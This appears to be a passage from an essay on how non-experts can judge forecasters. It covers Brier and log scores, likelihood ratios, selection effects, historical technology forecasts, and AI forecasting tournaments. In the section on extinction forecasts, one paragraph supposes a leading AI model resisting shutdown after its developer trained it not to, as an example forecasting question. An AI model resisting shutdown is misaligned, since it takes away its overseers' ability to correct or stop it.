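| Question | A's forecast | B's forecast | Outcome | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | Happened | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 70% | 90% | Happened | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 20% | 5% | Did not happen | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 60% | 80% | Did not happen | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 80% | 95% | Happened | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Average | | | | 0.178 | 0.293 |

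Both forecasters were on the right side of 50% three times out of five, so they would tie on a simple count of hits. B did better than A on those three questions. But he was so confident in his two wrong forecasts that his average score is worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50% every time.

The forecasting website Metaculus describes a further check, which is to compare a forecaster's score with the score he should have expected. If an event's true probability is p, a forecast of p has an expected score of p(1 − p). B's five forecasts imply an expected average of 0.087, but his actual average was 0.293, which suggests overconfidence. A's expected average was 0.202, and the actual average was 0.178.

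Always saying 50% is often too easy a rule to beat. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) considers a dry place where it rains one day in ten. Anyone who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every day will score about 0.09 without knowing any meteorology, so a professional who scored 0.10 would have added nothing. For predictions about AI, a comparable rule might be that recent trends will continue at the same pace.

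### Comparing two people on one event

A listener often has only one or two predictions on which the experts clearly differed. He can still use them by asking how probable each expert had made what actually happened. On question 1, A gave the event 40% and B gave it 10%. It happened, and

0.40 / 0.10 = 4,

so the outcome favours A by 4 to 1. This number is the likelihood ratio. A listener who had thought A's and B's views equally credible beforehand, and had no third view in mind, should now put about 80% on A's.

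If the event had not happened, the ratio would have been 0.90 to 0.60, or only 3 to 2 in favour of B. B's forecast was more confident, so being wrong counted more heavily against him than it would have against A.

The ratios multiply when the questions are independent. For all five questions the product is 4 × 0.78 × 0.84 × 2 × 0.84, or about 4.4, so the whole set favours A only slightly more than question 1 did alone. MacKay discusses the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. The worst Brier score for one question is 1, but a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad log score, which seems right for someone who claimed to be certain.

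A likelihood ratio is only a comparison. Evidence can favour A over B by 4 to 1 when both of them are poor forecasters.

### How many predictions it takes

Five questions are far too few to show that A is better than B. Suppose A's long-run Brier score is better than B's by 0.05, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions. Luck can then easily reverse their order on any one question. After N independent questions, the average difference has a standard error (the typical error due to luck) of 0.25/√N.

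After 25 questions the standard error is 0.05, as large as the gap itself. After 100 it is 0.025, which puts the gap at two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously. Even then, the observed gap will fall below the true one about half the time, so a listener would miss a real difference in skill about as often as he found it. To have an 80% chance of detecting it he needs the gap to be about 2.8 standard errors, and

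N = (2.8 × 0.25 / 0.05)² = 196,

or about 200 questions.

The 0.25 figure for the spread luck adds per question depends on how much the two forecasters disagree. MacKay shows that this spread is no larger than the typical difference between their forecasts, so 0.25 suits people who usually differ by about 25 percentage points. For people who differ by about 10 points, a gap of 0.02 over 100 questions is already fairly convincing.

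The better forecaster is usually ahead well before her lead is convincing. Aldous simulated 100-question tournaments between forecasters whose probabilities were typically wrong by 10 and by 25 percentage points, a true gap of about 0.05. The better one finished ahead 97% of the time. Smaller differences are harder to see. In Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a simulated forecaster who was off by 6.5 points on average still beat a perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. One commenter on the article asked whether a difference that 100 questions can't reveal is worth caring about. Another replied that being consistently off by 10 points does matter, and that even this is hard to detect. An error of that size plainly matters when estimating the risk of human extinction, where it could mean the difference between 1% and 11%.

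Luck matters more when a listener picks the winner from a large group. Aldous simulated 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. Over 100 questions, the winner most often ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won. They all made nearly the same forecasts, so their scores were close, while a few of the many less accurate contestants happened to err toward what occurred. When Aldous assumed that even the best contestants made sizeable errors, good forecasters won more often, though still less often than one might expect. His model assumes that contestants' errors are independent, which he admits is unrealistic.

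MacKay had the same experience himself. He won his mathematics department's World Cup tournament in 2010 by a margin of 0.002, beating a head of department who had been copying bookmakers' odds. He estimated that a convincing margin over the 64 matches would have been about 0.02, and concluded that he had probably been lucky. Thousands of people now make public predictions about AI, and journalists tend to find whoever was right last time.

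### How a record can mislead

Vague wording becomes apparent when people who agree about what happened still disagree about whether a prediction came true. In 1949 the novelist Robert Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". A man orbited the earth twelve years later. Yet the graders of a collection of old predictions marked this one incorrect, and a reader of Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) objected. Whether Heinlein was right presumably depends on whether "space travel" means a few astronauts or regular trips for the public, which he didn't specify. A novice can test a prediction by asking two people with opposite views on AI what would count as a failure. If their answers differ, he should leave the prediction out.

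Supporters and opponents of an expert each remember the predictions that fit their opinion of her. A list of successes that omits the total number of predictions is a sign of this. Three correctly predicted breakthroughs are weak evidence of her skill until the listener knows whether she made four predictions or forty.

Counting only famous predictions can exaggerate someone's skill, and it can even pick out the wrong people. A correct call about an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement, according to *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, which draws on a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts published in the *Wall Street Journal*. Suppose that one in ten proposed breakthroughs happens. An enthusiast who gives each of them a 90% chance will have foreseen every success, but his Brier score will be 0.73. That is far worse than the 0.09 of a forecaster who gives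 each of them a 10% chance and never appears to have foreseen anything. The same applies to someone who predicts disaster every year until one arrives.

Even a complete list of forecasts may contain fewer separate tests than forecasts, because many outcomes can share one cause. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of someone who, before the American election of 2024, forecast dozens of political and economic events for 2025. Many of them depended on who won. A forecaster who assumed one winner had about an even chance of looking brilliant, and a better chance of coming top than a careful rival who allowed for both results. If the differences between two forecasters' scores on 100 questions have a pairwise correlation of just 0.1, they carry about as much information as nine independent questions. In AI, someone who predicted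 that larger models would keep improving could be right about twenty benchmarks at once, but this is closer to one success than to twenty. A listener can check for this problem by asking which single belief explains most of the correct forecasts, then seeing how much of the forecaster's lead remains without them.

A forecaster can also get a good score by choosing easy questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster whose average Brier score is p(1 − p), with p below one half, will on average worsen it by answering any question whose true probability lies between p and 1 − p. A forecaster with a score of 0.09, for example, protects it by avoiding every question with a probability between 10% and 90%, even when she knows the probability exactly. Conversely, as Huang mentions, a leading scientist may have a poor record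 because she only takes on very hard problems. A listener should suspect that a forecaster chose easy questions when nearly all of her forecasts were close to 0% or 100% and nobody disputed them at the time.

The best remedy is to compare two people only on questions that both answered. When this isn't possible, researchers adjust the scores. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts forecasters' average score on each question and divides by the standard deviation. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty and adds back the average difficulty. But MacKay warns that there is no fully fair way to compare scores from tournaments on different events.

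Skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, compares judging an informant to testing an instrument. A thermometer that works in a kitchen may be useless in a furnace. Paleka and colleagues looked at a set of 6,402 questions from ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting systems, and found that over half concerned security and defence. Nearly all of those came from a single database of armed conflicts, so a high score on the set might show little more than skill at predicting conflict statistics. A listener can spot this problem by breaking a record down by subject and by how far ahead the forecaster was looking.

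An average score can also hide the skill that matters most for catastrophes. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions on events with a 50% chance and 50 on rare events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the others, and scores about 0.125. Another has no insight into the rare events but does fairly well on the others, and scores about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster looks stronger, although anyone worried about disasters should prefer the first.

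### Forecasts of extinction

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in the usual way, because no one will be left to record it if it comes true. While people survive, the evidence builds up very slowly. Suppose one expert gives extinction by the end of 2050 a 50% chance and another gives it 1%. If people are still here in 2051, the likelihood ratio will favour the second expert by 0.99 to 0.50, or about 2 to 1, after 24 years. If the first expert spreads her risk evenly over the period, a single year of survival favours the second expert by only about 1.03 to 1. So our survival to date is very weak evidence against those who warn that AI will kill everyone. Because survival is also the only direct evidence anyone will ever see, this part of the record can never count in favour of the pessimists.

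One substitute is to score intermediate predictions, about things that should happen earlier if an expert's picture is right. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for example, included questions about nearer events alongside extinction. Such predictions help to compare two sides only where they gave different probabilities. If both said 90% that AI would soon outperform most mathematicians, and it does, the result doesn't favour either side.

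It would be better to ask experts whether, by a stated date, outside testers will find a leading model resisting shutdown after its developer had trained it not to. If a pessimist gave this 40% and a sceptic 10%, a confirmed case would favour the pessimist by 4 to 1. It would be evidence about their views on the models of the next few years, and less directly about their views on superintelligence. Before the result is in, the listener should ask both of them how much it would change their estimate of the risk of extinction. An expert who answers "not at all" is treating the prediction as irrelevant to the main dispute, and should get little credit in that dispute for being right.

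Conditional predictions have the form "if X happens, then Y will follow by a certain date". They are useful because they can separate how fast AI will advance from how it will behave. People who expect slow progress and people who expect rapid progress can both say what they think would follow if a company released a system able to do a month's work unsupervised. But nobody scores the forecast if X never happens, so a forecaster risks nothing by making a bold claim about a condition she is sure will never be met. The conditions should therefore be ones that both sides think fairly likely.

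Nonexperts can also check conditional forecasts for consistency without waiting to see what happens. An expert's overall probability of extinction must lie between her probability if X happens and her probability if it doesn't. Someone who says 20% overall, but 30% if governments regulate AI strictly and 25% if they don't, has contradicted herself, and noticing this takes no knowledge of AI. An expert whose numbers are consistent may still be wrong.

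## Builders and outsiders as forecasters of earlier technologies

No forecast of superintelligence has reached its target date, but people have been predicting other technologies for generations, and we can now check many of those predictions. This record is the best available evidence on whether people who work on a technology forecast it better than informed outsiders.

A proper test would ask builders and outsiders the same questions about what will happen by set dates, then score the answers when those dates arrive. Researchers have seldom done this, though the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recently did, asking specialists and superforecasters about climate technology as well as AI. Most other researchers have either scored forecasts without comparing the groups or compared the groups' opinions without waiting to see who was right. A difference in opinion doesn't show which group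 is more accurate, and both may be wrong.

### Specialists outside their specialty

The best-known comparison concerns politics and economics. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going, according to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Tetlock collected checkable predictions from a widening range of experts and waited to see whether they came true. In his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that the specialists had done barely better than chance.

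Tetlock studied 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. He asked them for forecasts inside and outside their specialties, typically about whether something would rise, fall or stay about the same. They did about as well outside their specialties as inside them. Undergraduates who had read short briefings did clearly worse, and simple rules that extended recent trends did better than the experts. Some knowledge helped, but a specialist's extra knowledge added little to what a well-informed outsider already had.

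Tetlock's result may not hold for technology. Kahneman and Klein regard long-term political events as effectively unpredictable, so the specialists could learn little from experience. An expert on Poland also has no control over what Poland does, whereas an engineer helps decide what her company builds and sees the test results first. Tetlock's finding therefore bears more directly on claims about how governments would respond to AI than on claims about what next year's models will be able to do.

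### Energy costs that specialists got wrong

The best evidence from scored forecasts of technology comes from energy. Governments want to know what solar or nuclear power will cost decades from now, and researchers often ask specialists through a structured survey called an expert elicitation. *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*, by Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues, describes the usual method, in which each specialist gives a low, a middle and a high figure for the cost in some future year. The specialist thinks there is only a 10% chance that the real cost will fall below the low figure.

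In 2015, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues asked 163 of the world's leading wind experts to forecast wind energy costs for their *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs*. Berkeley Lab, one of the laboratories that ran the survey, compared the forecasts with estimates of actual costs up to 2019–20 in *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021). Wind power had become cheaper than even the experts' low figures implied, both on land and at sea.

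The forecasts missed badly, but they shouldn't be counted as 163 separate failures, because one unexpected fall in costs contradicted nearly all of them. The miss also doesn't show that outsiders forecast better, since Berkeley Lab adds that virtually all forecasts from around 2015 were wrong. Some of the likely causes also lay outside engineering. A turbine designer might have foreseen how quickly turbines would grow, but she had no special insight into interest rates, the price of materials or governments' use of competitive auctions. The 140 experts whom the same laboratories surveyed in 2020 expected future costs about half as high as the 2015 group had.

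*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested specialists' forecasts and four statistical models against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies, at most ten years after the forecasts. The models assumed that costs would keep falling at their past rate, either with time or with total installed capacity. Their ranges contained the real cost much more often than the specialists' ranges did, and their middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. Both methods overestimated costs for five of the six.

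An outsider using past prices could therefore have forecast costs better than the specialists, at least in this case. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports that the researchers are cautious about generalising because they could compare only a few technologies, whose costs tend to move together, over one short period. Some of the specialists' ranges did include the real cost. The models also need a price history, so for a technology that hardly exists yet, specialists may be the only source of forecasts.

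Part of the specialists' trouble was overconfidence. Meng and colleagues found that specialists generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 than the models did. Most of the solar power surveys that Verdolini and colleagues reviewed took place before prices began to fall rapidly in 2010. The reviewers could not tell whether the specialists had missed a lasting change or a temporary dip in prices. Later evidence points to a lasting change. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, recent studies have found that many forecasts are still too pessimistic, especially about solar panels and batteries.

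Specialists may do better if researchers ask them about something they observe directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work from 2024 in which Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much it had to be customised for each site, rather than what it would cost. They then used the history of comparable technologies to turn those ratings into cost forecasts. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. This division of labour is sensible because engineers deal with complexity every day but hardly ever find out whether their ten-year cost forecasts were right.

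### When industry and academia expect different things

None of those results separates people in industry from academics. Several studies do, but they compare only the two groups' forecasts, which can't be checked for accuracy until 2030.

*The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three surveys of 67 American and European experts. Compared with academics, people in industry expected reactors to cost about 32% more to build, and people in public institutions expected them to cost about 14% more. The authors suggest that industry experts are more likely to think about the rising cost of labour, materials, licences and permits. Similarly, Americans expected costs about 22% lower than Europeans did, and Europe had more recent experience of building nuclear plants and going over budget.

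Both gaps are what one would expect if building something teaches people what can go wrong. There is also weak evidence that the pessimists were closer to the truth. According to the review by Verdolini and colleagues, nuclear costs had risen in the past, and the experts as a whole were more optimistic than that history would suggest. A firmer test would be to compare the forecasts with actual costs in 2030.

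The gap does not appear everywhere. In *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions*, Verdolini, Anadon and colleagues used data on 65 solar power experts from five studies and found that an expert's type of employer made no difference to the central estimates. In *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini pooled 16 surveys of 169 experts on five technologies. In their best-case cost estimates, academics were more optimistic than industry experts about nuclear power and carbon capture, but more pessimistic about biofuels. The authors offer a plausible reason why nuclear differed from solar. Companies had been installing many solar panels, so academics and industry experts could watch the same events, whereas few people in either group had recently seen a reactor built.

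If that is right, builders know more than outsiders mainly when the relevant experience is private or rare. Once a technology is widely used, outsiders can learn much of what builders know.

Nemet and colleagues also measured each expert's confidence by the width of the range they gave. Academics' ranges were about 12% wider than those of people in industry, so industry experts were more confident. This is weak evidence against MacKenzie's idea that makers have more doubts than users, since an industry expert may operate reactors that others designed. The paper also attributes the difference mainly to the nuclear experts, but elsewhere describes nuclear academics as less uncertain than their industry counterparts. The way researchers asked the question made more difference than the expert's employer. Experts interviewed in person gave ranges about a third wider than those who answered online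 or by post.

*Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) found that the people closest to a technology were too optimistic about it. The study used the German Delphi survey of 1993 and the Austrian one of 1998. Delphi surveys question a panel repeatedly and show its members a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Panellists who rated their own knowledge of a topic more highly were more optimistic about it. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government. Tichy attributes this to their involvement in the work and to their underestimating how hard it is to bring an invention to market and get people to use it.

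However, Tichy inferred the bias from a difference between groups. The best-informed people might have been more hopeful because they knew of progress that others hadn't heard about, and only comparing the forecasts with the outcomes could rule this out. Either way, he is right to recommend panels that mix experts of different grades and employers, instead of panels made up only of top specialists.

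Other evidence does show insiders being too optimistic about their own projects. Companies developing cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, mostly missed the dates they announced for products. These companies need to attract money and staff, and people who think a technology is hopeless rarely publish a date for it, so published forecasts lean towards optimism. Large construction projects have a similar history. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the benefit-cost ratios used to justify them are often wrong by a factor of several, especially for railways.

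Insiders can also be too pessimistic. Wind and solar specialists overestimated costs, and nuclear industry experts were more pessimistic than academics. The direction of the error seems to depend on whether the forecaster is promoting a project or has just seen one run over budget.

### Twenty and thirty years ahead

Warnings about AI often look decades ahead, and few researchers have scored forecasts that reach that far. Three studies contain most of the evidence. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reviews 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had thought very likely by the end of the twentieth century. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) examines what accurate forecasts have in common. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*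 (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scores 81 predictions about the weapons and equipment of 2020, and also reports an earlier study of mental health care.

| Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's innovations (Albright) | 1967 to 2000 | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% overall, but about 80% for computers and communications |
| Scenarios for mental health care | 1981 to 2011 | The scenario did or did not occur, as predicted | 13 of 18 |
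| Technology events (Fye and colleagues) | 1 to 10 years | The event happened close to the stated year | 38–39% |
| Technology events (Fye and colleagues) | 11 years or more | The event happened close to the stated year | 14% |
| Military technology (Kott and Perconti) | 1990s to 2020 | A working system existed somewhere by 2020 | 76% on average, with partial credit |

The 14% and 76% results can both be right because the researchers scored different things. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the horizon in either direction, so a device predicted in 2000 for 2020 had to appear between 2014 and 2026. They would have counted a device that arrived in 2010 as a miss. Kott and Perconti would have counted it as a success, because they asked only whether it existed by the deadline. People may often be right about what engineers will build but wrong about when.

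Kott and Perconti took their predictions from five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a policy analyst's book, a study by army officers and a thriller by an intelligence officer. These writers mostly studied or used weapons rather than designing them, so Kott and Perconti's results show that informed outsiders can forecast well, but not whether designers would have done better. The sources contradicted each other, which would have allowed a direct comparison. For example, the policy analyst predicted that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons, while the novelist and the magazine writer expected lasers that could shoot down aircraft. Kott and Perconti decided that ranking the authors would be neither valuable nor fair, partly because a novelist aims to entertain and partly because they had ignored the policy analyst's careful statements of uncertainty.

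Several other choices in Kott and Perconti's *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) could have affected the score. They removed vague predictions and turned hedged statements into plain ones. Ten senior civilian scientists employed by the US Army judged the results about two years before the deadline. Kott and Perconti also did not count the important technologies that none of the five sources had foreseen. That is the largest gap for a listener worried about surprises, and they say such an omission is as serious as a false prediction. They still describe the accuracy as respectably high.

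Predictions about sensing, communication and computing scored 0.87 on average, against 0.65 for those about vehicles, armour and weapons with physical effects. Albright had found a similar gap in the forecasts from 1967. He suggested that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable by then, so forecasters could extend the trend. This should slightly raise a listener's trust in long-range forecasts of what AI will be able to do. It gives no comparable support to forecasts of what goals an AI would have, because there is no trend to extend.

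Fye and colleagues examined nine features of each forecast and found that only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they covered shorter periods. So a listener can usefully ask how far ahead a long-range forecast looks, and whether it rests on data or on impressions, before asking who made it. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), a second-hand account of the same research, experts did often identify events that later happened, which fits the idea that they are better at predicting what will happen than when.

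### Three famous disputes

People who argue about AI tend to cite historical examples instead of these studies. Three come up often, and each is more complicated than the lesson usually drawn from it.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the leading experimental nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. He soon had the idea of a chain reaction. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the process would sustain itself. He applied for a patent on the idea in 1934, and a team that included him and Enrico Fermi ran the first reactor in Chicago in 1942.

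Rutherford was the practitioner on this question and Szilard the theorist, and Szilard was right. But Rutherford had a good reason for his view of the methods he knew, because so few of the protons fired at nuclei hit them that the process used far more energy than it released. His mistake was to extend this view to methods nobody had tried. Szilard did not know which element would work, and one of his early candidates was beryllium, which doesn't. Chemists in Berlin found the crucial reaction, the splitting of uranium, only in late 1938. Szilard was also hardly an outsider to science, since he was a trained physicist who soon began doing nuclear experiments himself. In 1933 he had a specific mechanism that Rutherford's objection did not cover, and a nonexpert might have been able to notice that.

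Builders can misjudge their own work, as Wilbur Wright did. In a 1908 speech in Paris, he recalled telling his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. He had made the prediction after a discouraging season in which their glider produced much less lift than they expected from published tables. They flew in December 1903, and Wilbur said in the speech that he had distrusted his own predictions ever since.

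People cite this story to show that even those closest to a breakthrough may not see it coming. But builders can also expect success too soon. Samuel Langley, who was also building an aeroplane, with government money, was confident enough to invite the press, and his machine fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew. Outsiders did no better. In October 1903, a *New York Times* editorial had suggested that a flying machine might take between one and ten million years.

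Pessimists of this kind often contradict themselves. *Overconfident Pessimism*, a forum post on scientists' predictions, observes that people cannot consistently say that technology is very hard to predict and be sure that a particular invention is a long way off. If Wilbur Wright had no idea how to fix the glider in 1901, he could not have known that flight would take fifty years. The same reasoning applies to anyone who thinks AI is too unpredictable to forecast but is certain that superintelligence is decades away, or that it will arrive soon.

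The third dispute is still unresolved. Eric Drexler, an engineer who worked mainly from theory, argued from the 1980s that people could build "assemblers", machines that would construct almost anything by positioning reactive molecules. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, replied that this was impossible because controlling a reaction would require more mechanical fingers than could fit around it, and the atoms would stick to them. In an exchange published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain machinery that follows a program to build molecules. Smalley objected that this machinery works in water and cannot make many of the materials Drexler had in mind.

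Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, which fits Smalley's view. A working assembler would refute that view, but the lack of one does not refute Drexler's, because his claim that such machines were possible did not depend on one being built by a particular date.

A listener can't learn from these stories whether to trust builders or theorists in general. People remember Rutherford's remark because he turned out to be wrong. They do not retell the many occasions when a leading scientist dismissed a scheme and it failed, and nobody knows how many there were. One could get a fairer sample by taking every disagreement in a technical journal over some past decade, classifying the people on each side as builders or theorists without knowing who won, and then looking up the results. That would take a lot of work, and the classification would be difficult, as Szilard's career shows. Until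 someone does it, these stories are most useful for showing how a particular argument can go wrong.

### Which questions favour builders

Builders get quick feedback on near-term engineering, which gives them the stronger claim to forecast it well, but there is little direct evidence that they forecast it better than outsiders. In software, studies suggest that estimates by experienced staff are typically about as accurate as those of formal models. None of the studies that scored technology forecasts compared designers with informed outsiders on what the designers would achieve in the next year or two. A builder's public promises also deserve less weight than her private estimates, as the cultured-meat companies showed.

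When judging a cost forecast, a listener should start from the past cost trend if there is one. The comparison by Meng and colleagues supports this, though it covers only six technologies. Specialists can then say whether anything is about to break the trend, such as a new safety rule or a material shortage. Where a technology has no price history, people who have built something similar may know about obstacles that academics overlook. Nobody will be able to test this on the nuclear forecasts before 2030.

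Forecasts of timing have a worse record, though researchers disagree about how much worse. Fye and colleagues found low success rates, but validation studies for TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, put its average error on forecasts ten years out at about three years in one direction and one in the other. An error of three years in ten would still have been a success by Fye and colleagues' standard. The two groups of researchers may have chosen very different questions, or one may have judged results more generously. Neither result shows whether builders or outsiders are better at predicting dates. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, criticise earlier research on individual foresight for scoring accuracy without fully taking time into account. The usual scores may therefore undervalue someone like Szilard, who was right very early.

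The evidence is thinnest for forecasts of social effects. Kott and Perconti left their sources' many forecasts about how armies would fight in 2020 out of the scoring, though many of these looked prescient. The mental health forecasters got 13 out of 18 scenarios right, but coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in 20. Tetlock's experts are the only large sample, and their forecasts were about politics and did not involve any new technology. Earlier technologies therefore provide no good evidence that building a machine helps an engineer predict how a society will react to it.

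## Builders and outsiders as forecasters of AI

In the first few decades of AI research, builders forecast their own field badly. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed bringing ten researchers together at Dartmouth College the following summer to work towards machines that could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in two months. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who built no AI systems, compared the field to alchemy in a report for the RAND Corporation. He argued that programs following explicit rules lacked the intuition and sense of relevance that people rely on, and that the programs' early successes would not lead to general intelligence.

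Progress then slowed much as Dreyfus had expected. He was less reliable on details. He mocked the chess programs of the day, then lost a game to a new one in 1967. In 1990, Dreyfus, the outsider, would still have looked like the better forecaster. The two sides are harder to judge now, because he was right about the methods of his time, but machines that learn from data have since done most of what the Dartmouth group hoped for, about sixty years late.

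In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that experts' dates looked much like nonexperts' dates. Over a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were made, which suggests that few of the forecasters were responding to the state of the research. Some of the predicted dates had already passed without such a machine, but Armstrong and Sotala couldn't tell whether experts or nonexperts were more accurate about the rest.

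### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, about half specialists and half superforecasters, first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with members of their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another mixed team's arguments. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* says the tournament rewarded participants both for their own accuracy and for explanations that made others' forecasts more accurate.

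The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median domain expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 20% and 9%. The two groups differed most on AI. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that four months of paid argument did not materially change either group's forecasts.

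These experts may not have been typical of their fields. Readers of the announcement cited figures from the full report showing that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. In a separate survey, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute guessed that the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, since most had thought about the subject before or were used to working with probabilities.

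By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including four about how well AI would do on difficult tests. Three of the four were about benchmarks, or fixed sets of test problems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). The fourth asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

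| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off every time. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3% and the other group gave 8.6%. Brier scores would almost hide this difference, because the two forecasts score about 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. The likelihood ratio shows it more clearly, because the other group gave the actual outcome about 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

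All four results depended largely on how fast general-purpose language models would improve, so they favour the experts by far less than the 65 to 1 that a listener would get by multiplying the ratios as if the questions were independent. Suppose that experts had given rapid improvement a 25% chance and superforecasters 10%, and that rapid improvement would produce all four results while slow improvement would produce none. The four results together would then favour the experts by only 2.5 to 1. The questions were not quite that closely linked, but the right figure is probably much nearer to 3 than to 65. At 3 to 1, a listener who began with equal trust in the two groups on the speed of AI progress should now put 75% on the experts' view.

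Even this may give the experts too much credit for knowing about AI, since specialists also expected more progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate. The median expert thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster thought $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A group that tends to be optimistic about technology will seem knowledgeable about any field where progress speeds up.

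Over all 38 questions, experts answering in their own domains were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations lower. But individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of recent trends. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the rule that recent trends would continue.

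The institute had hoped to learn whether good short-term forecasters hold distinctive views about extinction. They don't seem to, since the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. A listener therefore can't cite short-term accuracy to defend either the low estimates or the high ones. But 38 questions measure an individual's skill poorly, so the tournament could have missed a modest relationship. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers did give lower estimates of risk. This is weak evidence for the sceptics, because knowing what a group believes is different from knowing whether it is right.

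### What researchers and expert panels expected

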